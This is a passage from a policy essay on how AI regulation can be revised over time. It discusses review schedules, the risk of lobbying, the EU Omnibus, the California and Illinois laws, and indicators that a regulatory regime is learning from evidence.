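A temporary override is better than a permanent one, because Congress would have to justify renewing it. But three years is ten doublings at the current pace, or about a thousandfold increase in time horizons. A state that found a gap in the first month would have to persuade Congress to close it or wait for the override to expire. States have also been learning from each other. Illinois added the outside audits that California had dropped, for example, and legislators elsewhere will soon be able to compare the results. A federal law could preserve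 some of this learning by setting a minimum and letting states go further, although companies would still face different rules in different states.

### Do reviews mostly weaken rules?

Companies with a lot of money at stake can afford to lobby at every review, while campaign groups may not have the staff to keep fighting over the same rule. McCray and colleagues suspect this is why such groups don't demand more reviews. If each review has a 5% chance of weakening a rule without good reason, the chance of this happening at least once in five years rises from 23% with yearly reviews to 64% with quarterly ones.

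The record for AI partly supports this objection. The Omnibus postponed or softened several duties, two governments lobbied for a higher threshold to help their own companies, and Anthropic revised its framework to weaken its promise to pause. But the Omnibus also added a ban, and it let the AI Office inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover.

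Older programmes don't show a general drift towards weaker rules either. American air standards have moved in both directions. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, became much stricter. It originally required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and by 1992 governments had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. Clearer science helped, as did the fact that manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Frontier developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model, so they have more reason to resist stricter rules.

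A rule can also weaken when nobody reviews it. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new law could have changed that figure. As computing got cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have fallen below the threshold, even if nobody had lobbied to weaken the rule.

The regulator can check the evidence every quarter without reopening the whole rule each time. It could tighten a rule immediately, but the change would lapse after six months unless legislators or a slower review confirmed it. To loosen a rule, it would have to publish its evidence, have an independent group assess it, and wait several months. Rules could then change in both directions. Schrepel warns that rules may become excessive if they can only get stricter, and invite capture if they can only get looser. Governments could also pay for public-interest groups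 to take part, as California already does in decisions about electricity and other utilities.

### Can companies plan?

A developer that builds a secure data centre to meet one rule may lose money if the rule changes a year later. Uncertainty about future rules also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers to follow each revision, and may discourage careful companies from complying early.

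With the Omnibus, a company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 learned shortly beforehand that it could have waited, while a company that hadn't prepared lost nothing. But the cause was an emergency change to a fixed deadline that Europe couldn't meet, which shows that rules with no planned revisions can be as unpredictable as rules with them. Companies would have had more warning if the original law had tied the deadline to finished standards, or scheduled a decision on readiness a year ahead.

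Companies mainly need to know when a rule might change, who will decide and how much notice they will get. The notice should depend on how long compliance takes. Meeting new security requirements for a building may take a year or two, while a developer that releases models every few months can add a new test within weeks. The regulator could promise not to penalise a company for following the old rule during the notice period, unless there is an immediate danger.

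Some uncertainty will remain, because nobody knows which abilities the next models will have. A fixed rule would only hide that uncertainty, since legislators would probably change the rule in a hurry after a serious incident.

### Signs that a regime is learning

The number of amendments is a poor measure, because legislators can change a rule repeatedly without finding out whether it works. An outsider can look for better evidence:

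- The regulator changes a threshold, or decides to keep it, and publishes the data and reasoning behind the decision.
- A particular incident leads to a particular amendment, and the regulator later checks whether the amendment would have caught it.
- Reviews happen on time, and someone publishes the results even when they embarrass the regulator.
- The regulator drops some requirements because they achieved nothing, and tightens others.
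- Before a rule starts, the regulator predicts what it will do, such as how many incident reports it will bring in, and afterwards compares the prediction with the result.
- The time between a new danger and a change in the rules gets shorter.

The EU does well on the second sign with its ban on sexual images, but less well on the first, since the Commission spent most of a year considering a new compute threshold without committing to one. California's first real test comes in 2027, when the technology department's first recommendations and the first yearly summary of incidents are due. If neither addresses the Hugging Face breach, which state officials decided fell outside SB 53, and the legislature keeps the current definition of an incident without explaining why, California will have failed to learn from the evidence it collected.
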